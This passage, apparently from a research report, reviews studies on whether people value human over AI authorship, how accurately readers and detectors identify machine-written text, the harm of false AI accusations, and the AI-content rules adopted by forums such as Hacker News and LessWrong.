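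The researchers interrupted the story just as the professor began replying to a student. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing work, up to six, they would do for it. The researchers drew an amount at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much had to give that amount.

| Measure | Difference with the AI label |
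|---|---|
| Rating of the story | 0.28 standard deviations lower |
| Money offered for the ending | 0.2 cents lower, from an average of about 18 cents |
| Work offered for the ending | 0.04 minutes less |
| Time spent reading | About 2% less |
| Share who remembered who said a certain line | 6.6 percentage points lower |

The fall in ratings was far too large to be due to chance, but the differences in money, work and reading time could have been. Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would have paid more for human writing. Most of this group thought human writing was more meaningful, and nearly two-thirds cared about writers' livelihoods. Yet within the group, people who believed ChatGPT had written the story offered about as much as people who believed Brown had.

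This result is weaker evidence than it looks that people don't act on their preference, because the study could easily have missed a small effect. A rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. If the fall in ratings had lowered offers at the same rate, they would have dropped by only about 1.3 cents. The reported figures imply a margin of error of roughly 2 cents either way, so the study rules out a large drop in what people would pay, but not one of 1.3 cents.

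Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, used computer games instead of stories. Across three studies with 1,025 people, some participants designed simple games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and an AI designed other games on its own. Players could offer up to a dollar to play one of these games instead of the basic version it came from. They offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones when the games were unlabeled, and 6.0 cents more when labels revealed the designer. Telling players that their money would go to the human designer made no detectable difference.

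Players could later recall who had designed a game 92.8% of the time, so inattention doesn't explain why the labels failed. Players without labels also hadn't worked out which games were which, since they gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being human-designed and the human ones 58%.

The experiment shows that people will knowingly buy a machine's work when they like it better. It is weaker evidence that they don't care whether a person was involved. The margin of error on the effect of the labels was about 6 cents, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference for human work. Every human designer also had help from an AI, which was disclosed on the labels. Raj and colleagues found that readers penalize a collaboration as much as a machine's unaided work, so the two labels might well have the same effect.

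Auctions can also measure what people will give up. *Valuing AI Art* (Lane, Pickard and Walker, 2024) is a registered plan for a laboratory experiment comparing bids for human and AI artworks. The subtitle of the 2025 paper that followed refers to "consumer indifference between human and AI production". The three researchers and Timo Heinrich then designed a larger study for *A Silver Lining?* (2026), a working paper. The plan for that study, also titled *Valuing AI Art* (2026), called for 1,068 people from the general population, each with £12 to bid for art prints or for mugs with a haiku on them.

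The winner of each auction pays the second-highest bid, so people do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. The researchers also planned to match human and AI items that people valued about equally without knowing the source, and to leave out items whose source people could guess. They predicted that bidders would offer less for AI-made prints and mugs. This shows that they thought their earlier finding of indifference might not hold for a wider public, though it isn't evidence of what people bid. Mugs are also useful to test because their owners keep them and can tell visitors who wrote the poem. Abel and Johnson point out that people might pay extra for human writing to show others what they value, which they couldn't do in a private experiment.

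### Why ratings and choices come apart

People who rate a story with an AI label may partly be giving their opinion of AI. That opinion can be sincere and still have little influence on what they pick. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people saw 50 unlabelled pictures and were asked to name a favourite. AI had generated 26 of the pictures, so someone choosing at random would pick an AI picture 52% of the time. The people with the lowest opinion of AI art chose one 47% of the time. Many of them believed a person had made their favourite, so they may have thought they were acting on their preference.

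The timing of the offers matters too, because someone halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, whoever wrote it. A label might have more influence on whether people start reading, a decision forum readers make dozens of times a day. Abel and Johnson recognise this limitation and use reading time as a partial check, but their participants had agreed to read the story and had to spend at least 30 seconds on it, while a forum reader can skip a labelled comment in less than a second.

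Ratings sometimes fail to predict payment even when authorship isn't the issue. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) found that people consistently preferred some generated texts to others, but these preferences weren't reliably linked to what they would pay. People may expect any text to be well written and see no reason to pay extra for good writing. If so, a label that makes a story seem slightly worse wouldn't change their offers much.

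Readers may also pay less attention to text labelled as AI-generated. Abel and Johnson's participants spent almost as long on the story with the AI label, but fewer remembered who had said a certain line. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long reports a larger effect in an experiment with 1,500 people, who retained 17% less information from a public health message if it began by disclosing that AI had generated it. On a forum, this loss would be easy to miss, because a member who half-reads a labelled explanation of how to claim a benefit would still count as a reader in the site's statistics.

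However, labels don't necessarily weaken a text's influence. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* describes an experiment in which policy messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and an AI label did not stop people from believing them. This supports the view that only the text matters.

The most important difference between the studies may be what people wanted from the author. People can enjoy the ending of a story or a minute with a computer game whoever made it. But in the research by Rubin's team, the people who gave up time to wait for a human reader did so because a human reader was what they wanted.

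Testimony should be more like the human reader than the game. Suppose a patient could pay a dollar for ten real accounts of a drug's side effects, or get ten invented accounts for free. Many patients would pay, and nobody would call that prejudice against machines. None of the payment experiments offered people this kind of choice. So they are some evidence that people won't pay much for human authorship as such, but little evidence of what people would pay when human authorship gives them something the text alone can't.

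### Whether people come to prefer machines

A preference that guides choices today may change as people get used to the alternative. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to think of a recent emotional experience and choose whether to tell a chatbot or another participant about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text conversation. Participants knew whether their partner was a chatbot or a human. Chatbots and human listeners alike had instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

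In Shi and colleagues' study, about two-thirds of participants chose the chatbot over a person. Those who did expected it to be much less judgemental, though slightly less supportive. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' study more often chose a human. Shi and colleagues suggest that the results differed because Wenger's participants exchanged only one message, whereas a live conversation gives people more reason to worry about being judged.

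People rated the chatbot's support above a human's only if they had chosen the chatbot. Those who had wanted a person but got a chatbot rated its support about the same as other participants rated support from human listeners, although they were somewhat more satisfied. Shi and colleagues also had a language model score the chatbots' messages for empathy. The scores were almost identical whether or not participants had chosen the chatbot, so participants' preferences seem to explain the difference in ratings better than the messages do.

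After the conversation, 70.1% of people who had talked to a chatbot said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues warn that talking to AI draws people away from one another, but most of this gap comes from people who became more willing to talk to a person. Based on the numbers in each group, about 68% of those who talked to a chatbot had chosen one beforehand, as had 62% of those who talked to a person. The share choosing AI therefore rose by about 2 percentage points among those who talked to a chatbot and fell by nearly 17 among those who talked to a person.

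Participants found human listeners much less judgemental than they had expected, so some people may choose machines because they overestimate how harshly strangers will judge them. The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, though, so we can't tell how many participants would have changed their minds without it.

Shi and colleagues count it as a limitation that the human partners were all strangers, because people who need support can often turn to a friend, a relative or a therapist. Strangers are the more realistic comparison for online discussion, but these listeners were paid participants following instructions, whereas forum members answer because they want to, and some of them are rude. Someone who posts about a divorce on a forum may also worry about everyone who might read it, and a private chat has no such audience.

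Five minutes is too short to tell whether a change lasts, so the team also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study. The 981 people in the analysis talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics, or anything they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human, and they could say yes to both.

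| Conversation topics | Would choose an AI: start → end | Would choose a human: start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Using a chatbot every day did not by itself change whom people wanted to confide in. Their preferences shifted toward AI when conversations could turn personal, but even then, many more people were willing to choose a human than an AI at the end.

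The size of the shift is uncertain because fewer than 40% of the 2,539 people who enrolled were included in the analysis. Many of the rest had skipped daily conversations or surveys. People who disliked talking to ChatGPT were probably more likely to skip them, which could make the shift look bigger than it was. The groups also started from different levels, although the researchers adjusted for this. Participants reported whom they would choose, which may differ from whom they turn to after a bad day.

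There is less evidence on whether the label penalty fades. Raj and colleagues found that it persisted from March 2023 to June 2024, and that people familiar with AI tools were not consistently more forgiving. Zhao's replication found a similar penalty for empathy with a 2025 model. But these are short periods for forming a habit, and Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* calls it an open question whether the penalty will persist, shrink or reverse as generated writing spreads.

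### Scarcity or habit

Abel and Johnson describe two possible futures for creative writing, and both could apply to online discussion. Machine-written text might take over because it is as good as human writing and much cheaper, or the market might split, with some people paying extra for human writing as they do for handmade goods.

The forecast that human writing will gain value is based on scarcity. When anybody can generate a good answer for almost nothing, another is worth very little. The supply of human attention can't grow in the same way, because people have limited time to read and reply. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* predicts that human mental effort will become "an artisanal good", much as handmade furniture did after the Industrial Revolution.

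Contrast with machine-made work may also make a person's contribution more noticeable. In an experiment from *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people gave a human artist more credit for a collaboration with AI if they had first considered art made by AI alone. They still rated the collaboration below purely human work.

Scarcity doesn't create value unless people want the scarce thing. Handwritten invoices are rare, and hardly anyone would pay more for one. Human posts will become more valuable only if they offer something that generated posts don't, and only if readers can recognise them.

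A preference for quality can also look like a preference for people. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher, Zhang, on why AI-made apps have become less popular. Zhang suggests that buyers may value scarcity and a human contribution, but also that many of the apps come from inexperienced developers and aren't as good. If inexperience is the reason, demand for human work could fall as the tools improve.

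If forum members were willing to give something up for human authors, it would mostly be time. They might move to smaller groups where they know one another, wait longer for replies, or put up with a more tedious sign-up process to keep bots out. A few might pay for a subscription.

The opposite forecast is that people will lose the preference as they get used to generated text. A member who gets ten useful generated replies may stop minding where the eleventh came from, and younger members may never have known a forum without generated replies. Other people's habits could also change what members do. If half the regulars on a carers' forum start confiding in chatbots, the remaining members will wait longer for a human reply, and some will eventually give up, even though they would still rather talk to a person.

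Habit and scarcity could both affect the preference for human authors, but in different kinds of discussion. The 28-day study suggests that people can come to rely on machines for facts without wanting to confide in them. People could therefore take questions with checkable answers to machines and still go to forums for human company. But the participants who discussed personal matters did become more willing to confide in an AI, so habit may also weaken the preference for human company.

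Listeners on Deezer, a music streaming service, seem to favour human authors. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the company reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that these tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams. Their share of actual listening is probably even lower, because up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that no real person was listening.

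However, Deezer labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so few listeners find them by chance. New tracks also compete with decades of popular music, and most songs by unknown human musicians presumably get few plays too. A fairer comparison would be with human tracks uploaded on the same day by equally obscure artists and also left out of recommendations. The low figures also don't show that people dislike how generated music sounds. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) found that listeners enjoyed generated music, and even preferred it, until they learned its source.

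A Gallup survey gives more support to the habit forecast, because it shows that many young people don't find it strange to talk to a machine about their lives. 404 Media reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) that Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice.

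But people who have tried an AI companion don't necessarily prefer one, and about 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may turn to AI because they have nobody else, or time with AI may make people lonelier. A single survey can't separate these explanations or show whether preferences are changing. Gallup would have to survey the same people again in a few years and ask whom they turned to first the last time something went wrong.

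None of these studies followed members of a real forum over time. A better test would let members choose, each time they post, between an immediate reply labeled as AI and a person's reply that might take a while. If researchers varied the wait at random, they could measure the preference in hours. For example, if most members would wait two hours for a person but few would wait two days, the longest wait a typical member would accept lies somewhere in between. A decline in that wait over a year would be evidence of habit, while an increase as generated posts spread would support the scarcity forecast.

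Researchers should separate requests for facts, personal experience and company, because the preference may guide only some of these choices. They should also record whether people read to the end, reply and return, since effects on behaviour may be smaller than effects on ratings. A simple experiment with two groups needs about 1,600 people in each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. About 270 in each group would give the same chance of detecting a rating penalty of 0.24 standard deviations.

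A forum experiment would need even more people, because members affect one another. If half the members of a forum get instant replies from an AI, they may stop answering the other half. Researchers would therefore have to assign whole forums, rather than individual members, to different conditions. They would also have to get the members' consent first, which the Zurich team did not do.

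## What happens when readers cannot tell who wrote a text

In most experiments on authorship labels, researchers told participants who had supposedly written each text. Forum readers are rarely told and have to judge from the words, so they can mistake a generated post for a person's or a person's post for a generated one.

### How well people can tell

Most people do little better than guessing when they try to recognise generated text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that asked people to identify generated text, images or voices. Only 2 of the 24 results on text were reliably better than chance. In one study, 151 consumers judged restaurant reviews correctly 53.2% of the time. In another, 565 people did about as well as chance at telling bots from humans by their social media posts. However, about half of the text studies had 21 readers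 or fewer, too few to detect a modest skill. Across the studies of application statements and academic writing, readers were right 58% of the time, so people may have a slight ability to recognise generated text.

Knowing that a machine might be present seems to help. In a study of 21 women that Ramos includes, those who knew their chat partner might be an AI identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. But it is hard to stay alert. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people judged news articles and couldn't reliably distinguish human writing from the output of six language models. Their accuracy fell after about 30 articles, and many forum readers skim more comments than that in a day.

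Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, came closer to a real forum by using questions about diabetes and back pain from r/AskDocs, a subreddit where verified doctors answer. They had GPT-3.5 write alternative answers, and asked 252 people to judge whether a doctor or the model had written each of three answers. Guessing would have got 1.5 right on average. Participants averaged 2.02 for back pain and 1.42 for diabetes. Neither experience of the condition nor a short training exercise made a detectable difference. The generated diabetes answers seemed warmer and more personal than the ones on back pain, and people took warmth as a sign of a human author. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones express sympathy much more convincingly.

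A few people are far better than most at telling whether a person wrote a text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine native English speakers to judge whether a person or a text generator had written non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and a text generator (GPT-4o in the first round) wrote the other half from the same headlines.

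| Readers | Machine-written articles caught | Human articles wrongly suspected | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who didn't use generators for writing | 57% | 52% | 4.0 |
| Five who often did | 93% | 4% | 4.4 |

The inexperienced readers' answers were close to random, but they were almost as confident as the experienced readers. Later rounds added articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, some reworded or disguised to sound human. Over all five rounds, the majority vote of the experienced readers was wrong about one of 300 articles.

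Inexperienced readers took any unusual or fancy word, or a neutral tone, as a sign of a model, and correct grammar as a sign of a person. Experienced readers knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do. They also noticed formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic conclusions, and that people repeat "says" where models switch to "notes" and "explains".

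Seeing a lot of generated text may not teach people these clues. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites earlier research in which exposure to mixed human and AI content online did not improve detection. This is compatible with Russell's result if people learn from feedback. Someone who prompts a generator knows where the text came from, but someone scrolling through a forum rarely finds out whether a guess was right.

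Russell and colleagues don't claim that their results apply to social media posts, which are shorter and less polished than magazine articles. They also chose their experienced readers by looking for people similar to one who had scored almost perfectly. Even so, one of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, because that reader relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. The five also voted independently, whereas people in a comment thread see one another's accusations, so if five of them call a post machine-written, four may be following the first.

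### How well software can tell

The best commercial detectors now do much better than most readers. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested these detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching texts by GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The research group Epoch AI tested detector versions from June 2026 on 495 human passages and on texts by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

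| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Amazon reviews, about 80 words: wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Human passages, about 500 words: wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Generated Amazon reviews: missed | 0–0.5% | 0.5–5% | 0–1.6% |
| Generated from a simple prompt, about 500 words: missed | 0% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Generated in imitation of a particular author, about 500 words: missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |

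The figures for reviews come from Jabarian and Imas, and the rest from Epoch AI. Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold, the score above which it labels a text machine-written, to the value that worked best on the texts they were testing. A forum would have to pick a threshold without knowing which posts were machine-written. Epoch AI used the detectors' default classifications, but its passages were much longer than most comments. A model needed only five samples of an author's writing to imitate it, and anyone with a posting history could supply those.

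Short comments are harder to classify because, as *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains, many detectors add up evidence word by word, and a two-line reply contains little of it. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that when texts were cut to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT caught 32% of the machine-written ones, down from 72%, though it still wrongly flagged only 1% of human texts. RADAR, another free detector, appeared to improve on short texts, catching 74% of the machine-written ones, but it also flagged 61% of the human ones. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), wrongly flagged human texts were most often 34 words long.

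Jabarian and Imas found that the detector Pangram largely kept its accuracy on texts under 50 words, but they judged GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for texts that short. The evidence for accurate detection at that length is therefore mainly about one product. La Cava and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving short comments out of their Reddit analysis.

Edited text poses a different problem for detectors because it may have no correct label. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both on essays written before ChatGPT. They seldom labelled these essays "AI", but the rate of false positives (human texts wrongly judged to be AI-written) was much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI use. For GPTZero, it rose about tenfold when low-confidence verdicts counted too. A forum that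 wants to catch light AI editing therefore has to accept wrongly flagging more people who used no AI. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested several detectors and concludes that they are not yet reliable enough to enforce rules that allow polishing but not generation.

Good detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated, and GPTZero classed 108 of them as human-written. The two detectors disagreed on only 10 of 500 articles that Pangram had classed as human-written. The comparison doesn't show which detector was right.

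### Writers whom detectors misjudge

An average error rate can hide much higher rates for some people. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts the best-known example, a 2023 study of seven detectors. They wrongly flagged as machine-written more than half of the essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, but hardly any by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors flagged them less often, even though a machine had now helped write them.

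In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 free AI-text detectors on non-native writers' manuscripts from before ChatGPT's release, and on the same manuscripts after human editors at a professional service had corrected them. Four detectors flagged practically everything, and four flagged fewer than 1% of the originals. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% of the originals and 32% of the edited versions, while MAGE flagged 17% of the originals and 8% of the edited versions. The detectors were evidently responding to style, since the author and the content had not changed.

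These results don't show that every detector is unreliable. One that flags everything may only need a different threshold, and Park and colleagues tested no commercial products. The study shows that editing changes how detectors classify a manuscript, but it included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show whether non-native writers fare worse than others.

Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested a common complaint from autistic people that their writing is mistaken for AI's. They compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from communities for autistic people and from general communities with similar personal stories. An AI detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autistic communities as AI-generated and 1.5% of the others. When the researchers cut all the posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is small but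 unlikely to be due to chance. However, they used a 2019 detector built to recognise text from GPT-2, and they couldn't confirm which posters were autistic.

### When most accusations are wrong

The share of readers' suspicions that are right depends on how common machine-written text is, as well as on the readers' skill. A reader might correctly suspect 60% of machine-written comments and wrongly suspect 30% of human ones. If 50 of 1,000 comments are machine-written, this reader suspects 30 of them and 285 human ones, so only about 10% of the suspicions are right. If 400 are machine-written, the same reader suspects 240 of them and 180 human ones, so about 57% of the suspicions are right.

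A detector that catches 90% of machine-written comments and wrongly flags 1% of human ones does much better. If 50 of 1,000 comments are machine-written, it flags 45 of those 50 and about 10 human ones. The table compares the results for a forum at these illustrative rates with those at the rates from the first round of Russell's study.

| Who judges | Caught | Wrongly suspected | Accusations right if 5% of comments are machine-written | If 40% are |
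|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative reader | 60% | 30% | 10% | 57% |
| Illustrative detector | 90% | 1% | 83% | 98% |
| Inexperienced readers of articles | 57% | 52% | 5% | 42% |
| Experienced readers of articles | 93% | 4% | 55% | 94% |

If 5% of comments were machine-written, inexperienced readers would do no better than if they accused people at random, and almost half of experienced readers' accusations would still be wrong. The odds that an accusation is right equal the odds that any given comment is machine-written, multiplied by the ratio of the catch rate to the false-positive rate. Avoiding false positives matters more than catching every machine-written comment, because halving the detector's false positives would double those odds, while raising its catch rate from 90% to 100% would increase them by only about 11%.

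Machine-written text may be even rarer in Reddit replies, 98.1% of which Pangram classed as human-written. If 2% of comments are machine-written, the illustrative detector is correct about 65% of the time when it flags a comment as machine-written, and the illustrative reader is correct about 4% of the time. The same reader could reasonably be much more suspicious of a long LinkedIn post.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that anyone using a detector should first decide what share of innocent people they are willing to accuse, and then set the threshold to match. In their test, only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much machine-written text. Even at that rate, a platform would wrongly flag 500 comments a day if people wrote 100,000. The same people may be wrongly flagged repeatedly, because a style that triggers a detector once is likely to trigger it again. A second flag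 on the same member is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### Suspicion spillover

When readers know that any post might be machine-written but can't tell which ones are, they may start to trust all posts less, including those written by people. This loss of trust in human-written posts is suspicion spillover.

Some spillover is reasonable. In the earlier drug example, one patient's report of nightmares was three times as likely if the drug causes them, so it raised a reader's estimate that the drug does from 20% to about 43%. Now suppose that, if the drug doesn't cause nightmares, 40% of such posts would come from generators, which would have produced them either way. A post is then only 2.2 times as likely if the drug causes nightmares (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1), and a reader who can't tell who wrote it should raise the estimate only to about 35%, even if the writer was a real patient.

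But if generators produced only 5% of such posts, the estimate would still be 42%. Readers overreact when they dismiss patients' stories because a few might be invented, at least on a forum where machine-written text is as rare as it seems to be in Reddit replies.

Researchers were studying this kind of distrust before ChatGPT. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues showed people real Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. According to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants trusted hosts less when a label said the host had used an AI writing assistant. Shulman and colleagues add that the distrust arose only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) uses the usual name for this pattern, the "Replicant Effect".

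The Airbnb experiment shows that a false belief about AI can make people trust an honest writer less. The hosts who lost trust were the ones whom participants associated with AI. Spillover is slightly different because it would also affect the other hosts. Later experiments also had mixed results on whether people always distrust text they associate with AI. *Perceived Trust and Transparency* cites one from 2024 in which an AI label had no significant effect on credibility. *Analysis of the changes in the attitude of the news comments* (Mogi, Yasuo and colleagues, 2025) reports another in which readers gave a higher ranking to a generated comment that imitated an expert when they learned its source.

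Møller and colleagues measured suspicion in their forum experiment. It was much higher in groups with a chat assistant, but the experiment couldn't show that suspicion was why participants in those groups rated replies somewhat lower.

Research on peer support has so far produced more predictions than measurements of whether suspicion of AI spreads to human-written comments. For *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drafts or revises supportive comments and had 15 people use it on an imitation of Reddit. In interviews afterwards, some expected that if such a tool became common, people would doubt even comments written without it. One imagined a member wondering, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?" Another thought that someone in crisis who discovered that a reply was written with AI might feel worse than if nobody had answered.

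The participants were considering a community that didn't yet exist, and most were imagining someone else's reaction. Some also said that the tool would make them more willing to reply to distressing posts. A forum that adopted it might therefore get more replies from people who care, but also give members more reason to doubt that the replies are sincere.

*Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) examined 337 discussions on an established Chinese forum for people with lymphoma in which a member had openly mentioned using AI. The replies often addressed the member's medical question or distress without discussing the AI. In one thread, a chatbot's reading of some test results had frightened a patient. Other members checked the results themselves and offered reassurance, and only one briefly suggested that the AI had misread them.

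This is evidence that members can use AI in a support forum without turning every conversation into an argument about AI. It is weaker evidence about hidden use, because these members had told everyone what came from a chatbot, and the others still knew that they were helping a patient. The study also covered only what people wrote, so it would miss members who silently lost trust or stopped visiting. To measure spillover directly, researchers could show everyone the same human-written thread and warn only some readers that it might contain machine-written comments.

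### How readers and writers adapt

Some readers who can't tell who wrote a text accuse the writer of using AI. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes Jenny Campbell, a deaf woman who came to rely on writing as a child, when she struggled to communicate. She answered a Reddit question about mental health with three careful paragraphs, opening and closing with encouragement as she had learned to do. Someone replied that AI had written her answer. Over five months, she defended herself against roughly a dozen such accusations. She said it hurt that people didn't bother to read what she had written.

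Students, too, often complain of false accusations. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) counted 108 Reddit posts from students who said they had been falsely accused of using AI, and 33 from students who admitted cheating with it and getting caught. These counts don't measure how often accusers are wrong, because innocent students have more reason to post and some guilty ones may claim innocence.

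Readers also call writing "AI-generated" to say that it is bad. Dibia used a language model to score 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books and found that 4.4% alleged AI authorship. Among reviews of books about generative AI, the share was 35% (13 of 37). Some reviewers gave evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used the phrase for any shallow or formulaic book. An author can answer the first kind of accusation by proving their identity, but that won't satisfy a reader whose complaint is about the prose.

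A single common phrase can make readers suspect that a machine wrote a text. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged passages from recent research papers. One leaned towards machine authorship for 73% of the passages containing "rather than" and 34% of the others. For the second person, the figures were 50% and 17%. Both knew what the study was testing, but two other judges who didn't know showed the same tendency. The phrase may be a useful clue if models overuse it, but it is also ordinary English, so readers who rely on it will suspect many people who have always used it.

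Writers learn to avoid such phrases. Campbell gave up em dashes after reading that they were a sign of AI. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people who edited generated drafts to match their own style removed 23% of the em dashes. They also removed some words associated with AI but left others, perhaps because they didn't know about the association or were comfortable using the words. "Delve", once the most notorious of these words, appeared in none of the study's texts. Alex Reinhart, a statistician who compares human and machine writing, told WHYY that some patterns he had found in earlier versions of ChatGPT had shrunk or disappeared in later ones. People may therefore keep avoiding certain words, and suspecting others who use them, long after generators stop using them so often.

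Campbell now puts errors into her posts on purpose, which she calls "painful". Readers who know that models rarely misspell words may take an error as a sign that a person wrote the text, where they would once have taken it as carelessness. But errors are weak evidence of human authorship, because anyone can ask a generator to add some. The experienced reader in Russell's study who trusted informality detected none of the o1-pro articles that the researchers had disguised to sound human.

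Reading habits are changing too, though the evidence is mostly self-reported. Participants in Pang and colleagues' survey were confident they could recognise AI-generated text, and the researchers suspect that watching for it takes extra mental effort. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research abstracts rarely thought a generator had written the whole text but often suspected that one had helped. They were no better than chance at telling which abstracts were human-written, edited or generated. One objected to "unnecessarily complicated phrases" that a person had in fact written. Some readers, such as brandur, avoid guessing by skimming work by unfamiliar authors.

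These problems most affect people whose natural style resembles a model's. A post in *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?* quotes a writer who attributes their formal prose to years of schooling designed to produce it, and concludes that ChatGPT "writes like me". The Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, similarly argues that AI has learned to produce the kind of clear, economical prose that professionals have worked on for decades. The Guild's own test of detectors is somewhat encouraging. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognised the human texts, although other detectors got every one of them wrong.

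Software may therefore clear some writers whom readers would suspect. But an accused member has to persuade the other people in the thread, who may not trust a detector's result any more than they trust the member. Someone who writes formally can keep defending their posts, adopt a style that feels less like their own, or post less. A person who wants to pass off generated text as their own can ask the generator for a more casual draft.

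## Rules and labels that communities have adopted

Forum members who guess who wrote a post often accuse the wrong person, and some communities have tried to replace the guessing with rules. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman's *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) found rules about AI in 4% of the subreddits it examined in mid-2023, but in 20% of the largest 1%. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues' *AI Rules?* (2024) studied more than 300,000 subreddits and found that the number with such rules had more than doubled. Support groups were less likely than other communities to have them. They may have had less need, since La Cava and colleagues found very little machine-written text in forums on the most painful subjects.

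Three forums whose members care about careful argument have chosen very different rules:

| | Hacker News | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Not allowed | Allowed in marked blocks | Allowed, with an automatic label |
| Light AI editing | Not allowed | Allowed without a mark | Allowed, usually without a label |
| Who applies the rule | Members and moderators | Authors, then a detector | A detector, then moderators if the author objects |

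### A ban at Hacker News

In March 2026 Hacker News added "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments" to its guidelines. In 2025, dang had explained that the site had never allowed generated comments, even long before ChatGPT, and that the guidelines leave out plenty of things it doesn't allow. dang was then reluctant to write the rule down, partly because the area was fuzzy and changing fast, and partly because members were handling the problem well. That December a member asked for a written rule anyway, in *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden*. usefulposter's thread about the new guideline drew 4,102 points and 1,582 comments in about a day.

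The stated reason for the ban is that the site is for conversation between humans, which fits the view that people come to discussion for company. A generated comment breaks the rule even if it is accurate. Commenters have nothing to disclose, because the rule bars them from using a generator to write or edit.

Members do much of the enforcement. Under the Hacker News guidelines, they should flag egregious comments without replying or announcing the flag. If they suspect someone is a shill or a foreign agent, they should email the moderators rather than insinuate it in public, because such suspicions are "usually mistaken". The guidelines don't mention accusations of AI use, but handling those privately too would spare people like Jenny Campbell a public argument.

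The ban is easy to remember but hard to apply in borderline cases. dang found that people whose comments the site had classed as generated had used grammar checkers. The ban is hardest on people who need help with their writing, such as the member with dyslexia who objected to it, while members who write fluent English lose almost nothing.

### Marked blocks at LessWrong

LessWrong first tried to regulate how much work went into a post. In 2025, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* allowed established users to post AI-assisted text if they added significant value, had verified every claim and vouched for the result. They were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. A 1,000-word post would therefore take at least 20 minutes to edit and about four to read, so the writer would again work harder than the reader. First-time writers couldn't use AI text at all.

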